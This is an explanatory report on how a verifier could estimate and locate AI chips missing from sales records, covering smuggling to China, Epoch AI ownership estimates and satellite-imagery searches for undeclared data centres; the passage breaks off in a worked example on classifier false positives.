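# Finding Unrecorded AI Chips with Satellite and Aerial Imagery

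## What an unrecorded AI chip is and why anyone would look for it from above

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, and most of them publish enough revenue data for outsiders to estimate how many they have sold. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

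A verifier, which might be a treaty body, a government agency or an independent research group, starts out knowing roughly how many AI chips exist and who owns most of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to identify the companies that own a little over three quarters of the stock. The difficulty is the remainder. Some of it belongs to Chinese companies that the data group together, some belongs to smaller firms elsewhere, and some has no known owner.

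An unrecorded chip is an AI chip whose current owner a verifier cannot identify from sales records. It need not be illegal or even secret. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) distinguishes "completeness", which means accounting for every relevant chip, from "correctness", which means checking that owners use their chips as they declared. Looking for unrecorded chips is a completeness problem.

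### Four ways a chip leaves the records

Some AI chips are unrecorded because they were sold before records began. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. A registry created by a treaty or a law would include chips delivered before its start date only if their owners came forward or somebody reconstructed the sale from old invoices. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if a regime tracked every new chip from the factory onward, it would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement took effect.

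**Resale.** An owner may resell its chips, and the original invoice then names the wrong owner. China has a busy resale market, and selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects press reports on this trade. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising online in mid-2024, and a vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

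Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers usually get around the restriction through a company outside China that places an acceptable order and then forwards the goods. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to one such company. The sales record in a case like this looks complete, because the named buyer exists, paid and took delivery. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips with the capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

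**Production by a maker that does not report.** In this case, a verifier has neither a customer list nor a firm count of the chips made. Huawei is the closest current example. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers, without a breakdown by company. This gap is large because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance.

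The routes overlap. A smuggler who gets a chip into China normally sells it there, so the same chip may leave the records twice.

### Buyer, owner and location

Who bought a chip, who owns it now, and where it is located are separate facts, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Sales figures mostly show who bought the chips, and sometimes only the first of several buyers. Chip companies book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a firm that assembles servers rather than the company that will run them, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Weeks or months may then pass before anyone switches the chips on. Epoch AI's ownership estimates try to identify the company that controls the chips rather than the assembler, but they don't cover which countries the chips are in. The owner may also not be the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all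 the computing capacity they rely on, and Epoch AI counts those chips under the cloud companies that own them.

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across the company's sites. The buyer of the other roughly 50,000 is therefore known, but their location is not, and whether Megaspeed still owns them depends on where they went. The suspicion that they went to China is unproven, and Epoch AI allows in its model for the possibility that none did. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

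An address can be as misleading as an invoice, because it doesn't always show who controls or uses the chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two Nvidia customers based in California have Chinese owners. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that a country may not control a data centre on its own soil if a foreign company runs it. Chips can also be used remotely from another country. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users reach over the internet together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity.

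Satellite and aerial images can show that a building full of computers probably stands at a certain spot, and roughly how large the installation is. They cannot show who owns the computers, so a verifier still needs documents, declarations or a visit to find out.

### From the chip to the cooling equipment

No satellite can photograph a chip inside a building. What it can photograph is the equipment that gets rid of the chip's heat.

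Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 700 watts. The rest of the server, including ordinary processors, memory, fans and power conversion, raises the rating to about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Parshall finds that real workloads draw around 80% of that, or roughly 1 kilowatt. Practically all of this electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building to keep the chips from overheating. At a large site, the last stage of cooling usually happens outdoors, in chillers (refrigeration machines that cool water or another fluid) or cooling towers (which shed heat by evaporating water).

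The cooling equipment is big. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre listings describes it as rectangular units with fans on top, standing around the building or on the roof. Each chiller at the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, has 24 fans, and each cooling tower at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has two fans 5.5 metres across.

Many ordinary buildings have cooling equipment, so the sign to look for is more cooling than a building's size would explain. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that they need only about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a long row of towers is unusual and worth a closer look.

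The weakest assumption is that the cooling is visible. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building, but for now it is a significant exception.

Three units recur in this work. The first measures computing capacity. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, and Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic:

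H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Chip counts and H100e counts are easy to confuse but can differ substantially. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling to China is about 466,000 chips but 663,000 H100e, because many of the smuggled chips were newer and faster than the H100.

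IT power is the electricity drawn by the computing equipment alone, in megawatts. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole facility's power divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1.3 means that cooling and other overheads add 30%. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed 99 large sites with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts for the facilities as a whole, which gives an average PUE of about 1.3. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

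Ten thousand H100s at 1 kilowatt each need 10 MW of IT power, so at a PUE of 1.3 the site draws 13 MW. Working back from cooling equipment to chips is harder because Nvidia's more recent liquid-cooled servers use roughly half as much power per H100e as the H100 does, so a site that gives off the same amount of heat can have twice the computing capacity. An analyst who does not know which chips are inside has to guess from the site's date and likely owner.

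### Who wants to find these chips

One group of users enforces export controls. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner also describes growing interest among US policymakers in location verification, which lets a regulator establish where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require location verification for exported chips. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Such a rule does little about chips that have already been smuggled, so investigators have to find those by other means.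 C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

The other users are hypothetical so far. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor the development of powerful AI systems, and most of these proposals depend on knowing where the chips are. The smallest cluster that would need to be found varies enormously between them. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, would set the registration threshold at 16 H100e. Parshall calculates that a cluster of that size draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as 20 American households, which is too little to detect from orbit. At the other end, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*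 (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on uses of thousands of chips over several months, a scale at which imagery can help.

The idea of looking for AI chips from above came into the AI literature from arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses nuclear inspection, which distinguishes declared from undeclared facilities, as a model and sketches how a verifier might detect AI chips at undeclared locations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists remote sensing first among ten methods. It describes infrared imaging as especially promising because computing hardware gives off so much heat, but also lists ways to defeat the method, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

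Later reports give imagery a smaller role. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many modest sites. But they say searching could work if the sites of concern held more than 50,000 chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider unilateral techniques useful for showing broadly what another state is building, but of limited use for learning what its computers are doing.

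These are good reasons not to base a whole treaty on satellite imagery, but they are weaker objections to using it for the narrower task of finding chips that have already dropped out of the records. Supply-chain tracking works best on chips still in the supply chain. To locate a chip that left it in 2023, the verifier must either persuade the owner to disclose it or find the building that houses it.

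### The order of the work

A verifier first subtracts the number of chips it can trace from the number produced to find how many are unaccounted for. It then searches imagery for likely sites, checks whether each one is finished and running, and estimates how many chips it could hold. The verifier gets names from owners' declarations, since images don't show them. It then compares sales records, site estimates and declarations, and sends inspectors where they disagree most.

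The call for declarations can open before the search for undeclared sites and stay open during it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most existing capacity when an agreement takes effect, leaving detection for whatever stays hidden. Opening the call first lets analysts rule out declared sites early and spend their time on undeclared buildings. Keeping it open lets owners who kept quiet at first come forward before analysts reach their sites.

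## Counting the chips that sales records do not explain

The chips left over when a verifier subtracts traced chips from production are called the residual. A full calculation also removes chips that owners have scrapped or lost:

residual = chips produced − chips traced to an owner − untraced chips scrapped or lost

The last term counts only untraced chips. A worn-out chip that Microsoft bought has already been subtracted as one of Microsoft's chips, so subtracting it again would make the residual too small.

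### The mid-2026 estimate

Koopmanschap and Barten made this calculation in 2026 from Epoch AI's data, which ran to the end of 2025. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million had a known corporate owner, Chinese companies held another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. They expect that more work could trace much of this last group, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They give no detailed calculation for that figure, so it is an informed guess.

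The paper calls these units chips, but they are H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's best estimate is that Huawei made about 1.25 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, which is more than the 1.12 million given for all of China. Those Ascends have the capacity of only about 710,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers also bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia hardware through official channels, which brings the sum to 1.11 million. The paper's total is also consistent with H100e, since Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's capacity.

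According to Epoch AI, the five big American companies owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100e. Two more companies account for the rest of the 15.7 million: CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" that specialise in renting out AI chips, and the AI developer xAI.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
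| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Everyone else, known and unknown | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview updated in November 2026, reports that world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of those chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it ships as much capacity as the whole residual every six or seven weeks. Chipmakers sold over 10 million H100e in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the trend since 2024, the cumulative total will reach roughly 45 million H100e by the end of the year.

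### What supports the production figure

Few makers publish unit counts, so Epoch AI mostly estimates them from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the revenue that the company reports for AI computing hardware each quarter, splits it between chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price. The price is uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) outside China for $100 billion, which is $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which implies 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

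Huang's disclosures also allow a direct test of Epoch AI's model. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of its newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while the model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. (Huang's slide said 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) At about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, the model's Blackwell shortfall equals 1.15 million H100e. Its Hopper surplus offsets 0.3 million of that, leaving a gap of about 850,000 H100e, nearly the size of the residual. The gap is this large even though Nvidia is the maker whose numbers Epoch AI trusts most, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which gives most of its estimates a 90% interval of about 1.5 times in either direction.

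Counting Google's chips takes an extra step. Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom in total, then estimates a price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. In January 2026 it revised its assumptions about margins and about which TPU models Broadcom was making when. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their estimated capacity rose by 36%. In a fleet of nearly 4 million H100e, an increase of that proportion accounts for about a million.

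The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip, by contrast, was too high. Epoch AI had put the number at about 2.5 million until Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million, a difference equivalent to about 730,000 H100e. Epoch AI had based its figure on two large Amazon data centres, which it estimated, partly from satellite images, to hold about a million Trainium2s in total. That count is compatible with Amazon's total, so the error was probably in the guess about how many more chips Amazon had elsewhere.

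A forecast based on the supply chain was more accurate. Morgan Stanley predicted 1.1 million Trainium2s for 2025 based on how much capacity the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was setting aside for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Added to the roughly 300,000 from 2024, that matches Amazon's figure. Factory records are a promising check in general because few firms are involved. TSMC dominates the packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of these supplies the leading chip designers consume, but it starts from Epoch AI's estimates of finished chips, so any errors in those estimates carry over. A verifier would need the manufacturers' own records for an independent count.

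Among the large makers, Huawei's output is the hardest to estimate. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 Ascend chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses 800,000 and suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China.

Epoch AI's total leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi line and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these make up less than 10% of world capacity, but 10% of 20 million H100e would still be 2 million. Meta and Microsoft presumably hold most of the chips they designed, so including those chips would raise the counts of produced and traced chips by similar amounts.

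### What "traced" means

Epoch AI usually traces chips to their buyers by estimating each buyer's share of the seller's revenue. Nvidia says that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what the companies say they spend on equipment. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024 and Meta for about 11%.

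Nvidia's statements are imprecise enough to affect this count, since the "half" sometimes includes Meta and sometimes doesn't. Epoch AI thinks unlisted owners hold roughly a quarter of Nvidia's capacity. If that quarter makes up most of the 3.36 million H100e in the table, Nvidia's total is around 13 million, so each percentage point moved from named to unnamed customers is about 130,000 H100e.

CoreWeave is much better documented. It told US regulators that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024, and it reported its capacity every quarter in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of its fleet implies 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

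None of this tracks a chip beyond its first owner. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, proposes that the US government require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This rule would improve the traced figure for chips sold after it took effect.

Customs records also show where chips go, but they are incomplete. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips of all kinds to match its consumption, yet its reported imports are 3% of the world total. This is probably because many chips arrive inside servers, phones and other finished goods, which customs officers file under other headings. An analyst counting AI chips therefore has to look at server imports as well.

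Scrapped chips are a smaller problem so far. Epoch AI makes no deduction for them and expects an AI chip to last three to six years. Nvidia's computing revenue for the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, enough for about 900,000 A100s, the main chip of that period. Each A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100, so retiring all of them would remove only about 300,000 H100e. Most of these A100s presumably went to named companies, so the effect on the residual would be smaller still.

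Unsold chips can also be mistaken for missing ones. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's total excludes because it counts chips only once Nvidia delivers them to a customer. A verifier that counted chips as they left the factory would have to subtract the finished chips in that inventory.

### How a small error swamps the residual

Suppose a verifier has invoices and declarations for 19.2 million H100e and believes that makers produced 20.2 million. The residual is 1 million. If true production was 5% lower than the verifier believes, no chips are missing. If it was 5% higher, the residual is about 2 million, and if it was 10% higher, about 3 million. Because production is about 20 times the residual, each 1% error in production changes the residual by about 20%.

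Errors of this size are common. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs alone is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, a range wider than the whole residual.

The table above is less sensitive to production errors than this example because most of its holdings are shares of estimated production, so an error in the total moves the traced figure in the same direction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns about this correlation when comparing two companies' intervals. If a verifier replaces revenue shares with real invoices, the traced figure becomes nearly exact and no longer moves with the production estimate, so any error in that estimate carries over in full to the residual. A treaty body that collects invoices therefore needs factory records of similar quality, or its count of the remaining chips will be poor.

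### Estimating what smugglers moved

Researchers have studied smuggled chips more closely than any other part of the gap. They fall under "everyone else" in the table because the figure for Chinese companies excludes them and most seem to pass through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. At Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e, smuggled chips would be about a fifth of that group.

Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first counts chips as they leave the legitimate supply chain. It starts from twelve alleged cases, taken from indictments and press investigations, that total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. The next largest case, involving a company called Aperia, is about 10,000, and the smallest involves a college student with six A100s.

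In both of the big cases, it is uncertain how much hardware reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth of servers did, out of the alleged $2.5 billion. Epoch AI interprets other passages as meaning that at least half of the alleged total did. In the Megaspeed case, the true figure could be zero.

To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI divides the documented amount by an estimated detection rate. It has no direct evidence for this rate, so it draws on rates for other offences, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, among others. It uses a median of 25% and a range of 10 to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. It expects a higher detection rate than for drugs because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments.

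The estimate depends largely on the assumed detection rate. If 150,000 H100e from the documented cases reached China, a detection rate of 80% implies a total of about 190,000, and a rate of 10% implies 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full simulation of this route gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second method estimates the number of smuggled chips from vendors' sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000). It raises the upper bound for April to July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and one vendor reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of hardware. It then scales up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors whom journalists could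 find. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

Averaging the two simulations gives the published figure of 660,000. The resulting interval is narrower than either method's alone, which is hard to justify fully because the methods draw on some of the same press reports and may count some of the same chips.

Other estimates are close, but they aren't independent. CNAS put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS model to reach 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS. CNAS did gather some evidence of its own by searching three Chinese online marketplaces. It found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it considers the sellers' figures unreliable.

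Trade records provide a check that doesn't rely on these models. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds the mismatch consistent with smuggling on that scale. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. Some of those servers may already be included in the cases on Epoch AI's list, so adding the two amounts could count them twice.

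Epoch AI's customs-based estimates, released in October 2026, suggest that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China. Legal and domestic chips were 5.5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and the median smuggling estimate would add 3.3%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because they cover different periods and one series measures location while the other measures ownership, but the comparison gives no reason to think the smuggling estimate is far too high.

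Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or around 750 H100e at the same price, which is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS found another 56 chips in Chinese government records. Universities and research institutes bought these between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in documents and says that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, so its work is more useful for showing routes and buyers than for measuring volume.

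C4ADS also looked into who owns Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The imports are well documented, but the records leave the company's ownership unclear.

### Untraced owners and hidden owners

Most of the 3.36 million H100e under "everyone else" probably belongs to companies that aren't hiding. Epoch AI thinks the dozens of neoclouds may own the majority of it. Many of them work on "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that build up a country's own computing capacity. These projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia says the customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Tesla is also counted under "everyone else", although it has told investors that it has 120,000 H100e for training.

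These owners are untraced because a small research group working from public sources has not listed them. Nvidia knows far more because it estimates its sales to indirect customers from purchase orders and other internal data. A government that could demand those records would probably shrink the residual considerably without using imagery.

The Chinese total is similar in that some of the sites it covers are well known, including Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Other chips have a known location but are not in a data centre. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting to enter mainland China. Their combined capacity is nearly as large as the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

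Koopmanschap and Barten use their figure of a million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster is probably smaller, because reaching that size would require a single owner to hold every missing chip, and reporting on China's resale market describes many sellers and mostly modest orders. But chip production could be higher than estimated, which would raise the number of missing chips too. Chips counted as traced can also go missing. Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips it assigns to the largest buyers were resold or diverted to China, and it has matched only 15% of the world's total to particular sites. A tally that recorded only the importer would count Megaspeed's missing GPUs as traced.

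## Searching imagery for undeclared data centres

The residual shows how many H100e are missing but not where they are. If a million were missing and their owners had split them into clusters of 10,000, a verifier would have to search the world for 100 buildings, each drawing about 10 MW and some no larger than a supermarket.

Buying detailed images of every country and checking them by eye would be too expensive, so the verifier first uses documents and tips to pick areas to search. The verifier then scans free, low-resolution satellite images of those areas for large new buildings, and buys detailed images only of the candidates. An analyst identifies each candidate by the equipment around it.

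### Choosing where to look

Epoch AI usually starts from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts, then turns to permits. A data centre in the United States normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. The application may include the address, the number of generators and a site plan. Many local governments put these documents online, but this varies within the United States and even more between countries.

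Power companies often hear about a site early because it needs a grid connection. They also hold consumption records, in which a data centre appears as a high load that barely changes between day and night. Other facilities have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, and that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. The verifier can see these records only if the utility cooperates.

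Government policy can narrow the search area too. China's "Eastern Data Western Compute" programme, launched in 2021, favours Zhangbei county in Hebei for its wind and solar power, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. Searchers can also start from known data centres, because operators often build near one another. While Epoch AI was looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, it found Amazon and Microsoft sites that it hadn't known about.

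Someone hiding smuggled chips won't announce the site and probably won't apply honestly for a permit. Leads are more likely to come from a delivery address, a procurement notice or a tip from a former employee.

### From free images to sharp ones

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free, frequent images at a resolution of 10 metres, so each pixel covers 100 square metres. The Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates, with a planned footprint of 100,000 square metres, would fill about 1,000 pixels. A 2,000-square-metre building, enough for 10,000 H100s, would fill 20. At that size an analyst can see that something is there but cannot make out any equipment.

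Analysts therefore use these images to look for change. They can compare the least cloudy image from one month with an image from the same month a year earlier, when crops and shadows would have looked similar. Cleared land shows up first, then a roof. A Sentinel-2 image of Ajman from October 2024 shows the outline of the site and a dark line inside it. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

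This step misses chips that an owner moves into an existing warehouse, because nobody clears any land. It also picks up every new factory, housing estate and shopping centre in the area, so the next step is to buy better images.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 50 centimetres as the minimum resolution for recognising a data centre's main features. The large fans on cooling towers are clear at that resolution, but the smaller fans on air-cooled chillers are only clear at 30 centimetres or better. Commercial images start at around $15 per square kilometre, so it is affordable to buy them for a list of candidate sites but not for a whole continent.

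### What a data centre looks like from above

| Feature | Appearance | Often confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a row of large round fan openings | Towers serving a factory or a big office building |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | Ordinary air conditioning, backup generators |
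| Backup generators | Thin boxes in an evenly spaced row beside the hall | Chillers, parked containers |
| Substation | Grey slab with transformers, steel frames and cables | A substation serving a neighbour |

To tell a data centre from a warehouse, an analyst can start with the edges of the building. A warehouse has loading bays and trucks along its walls, where a data centre would have chillers and generators. The Federation of American Scientists advises treating a large building as a warehouse if it has only trucks and loading areas around it.

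An unusually large amount of cooling equipment for a building's size is still the most informative sign of a data centre, but it is harder to judge for a 1 MW site than for a 10 MW one, because hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use the same air-cooled chillers as small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US figures showing that 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers, and that these buildings contain 19% of commercial floor space.

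Backup generators and chillers both look like boxes in neat rows, but chillers have fans on top, which can't be seen in a blurred image. Exhaust stacks, if visible, also point to generators. Some sites use gas turbines as their main power source, and these are larger, with round exhaust stacks and square air filters. A lack of generators is weaker evidence against a data centre than it used to be, because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity than their peak demand.

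Substations look different from country to country. In the United States they are usually in the open. In China, operators often put a rectangular building over them, and the cables coming out of it may be the only sign that a substation is inside. Substations in the Gulf may also be indoors, partly to control their temperature. Even a substation in plain view may not supply the data hall beside it, and the cables that would show whether it does may run underground.

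Epoch AI relies on the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation to tell data centres from warehouses and factories. This works well for large, modern campuses but less well for ruling out cryptocurrency mines, which also house many computers, have a large power supply and need to remove a lot of heat.

### Finding Amazon in Madison County

Epoch AI's search for an Amazon site in Mississippi followed most of these steps. Epoch's researchers learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in the state, and then read that some were in Madison County. This reduced the search area from the 9 million square kilometres of the United States to about 1,900.

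The researchers then looked through satellite images of a large part of the county and noticed a big patch of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they found buildings that could be data centres. The design matched that of an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the most useful feature for identifying the site was missing. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* still lists the type of cooling as unknown. The site was identified by its resemblance to another Amazon building, but a verifier looking for a secretive owner's data centre may have no known building to compare it with.

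The search was easy in other ways too. Amazon had announced a $10 billion plan for two data centre complexes in two of the county's industrial parks, and the site that Epoch AI found is very large, with an estimated 284 MW of IT power and 214,000 H100e.

A verifier with access to the power company's files could have started looking for this project well before someone relying on newspapers. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to October 2023, about three months before the state approved the deal in January 2024, so free images already showed the work before the public had any reason to look there. Industrial Info reports that Mississippi's legislators voted for a $44 million incentive package without knowing which company would receive it. The power company did know, and one of its executives told Site Selection, a trade magazine, that Amazon had asked for help with two very large data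 centres before the legislation passed.

### Automating the search

Searching imagery by eye is practical for a county but not for a whole country. Researchers have been trying to automate the search for at least a decade. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, trained support vector machines, a standard kind of classification program, to recognise data centres.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, released a newer data centre classifier in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. They base their statement that satellites "reliably" detect facilities above 10 MW mainly on this test, although they acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

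"Reliably" is too strong, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites were in the sample or how many ordinary buildings the program wrongly flagged. Finding every large site means little if the number of large sites is unknown. If the sample contained ten, a program that misses a quarter of large sites would still find all ten about once in 18 attempts. A researcher would need to see a program find 59 out of 59 large sites to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20.

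The missing false-positive rate is a bigger problem, because a program can find every data centre by flagging almost every large building, which would make it useless for a search. The known sites in such a test may also be easier to recognise than a site whose owner is trying to hide it. The result does suggest that large data centres have recognisable features, and that these fade somewhere below 10 MW, where cooling equipment becomes ordinary, though four misses are too few to show at what size this happens.

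Automated searches over large areas exist for other kinds of building. In *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 1.3 million image tiles from five regions of South and Central Asia, at a resolution of about 15 centimetres, and compared several methods for finding kilns, showing that processing images on this scale is feasible. Data halls are harder to identify because they are large boxes that look much like warehouses, whereas kilns have a characteristic layout that a program can learn. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection of data centres mostly conceptual at present, because of this similarity to warehouses and because a model would need many training images.

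### One hundred sites among a million buildings

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false positives when its target is rare. Suppose that a verifier has a million candidate buildings, 100 of which are hidden AI data centres. Its classifier flags 95% of the hidden sites (its sensitivity) and 1% of the other buildings (its false-positive rate). These numbers are invented for illustration, but a million candidates is reasonable, since there are millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers.

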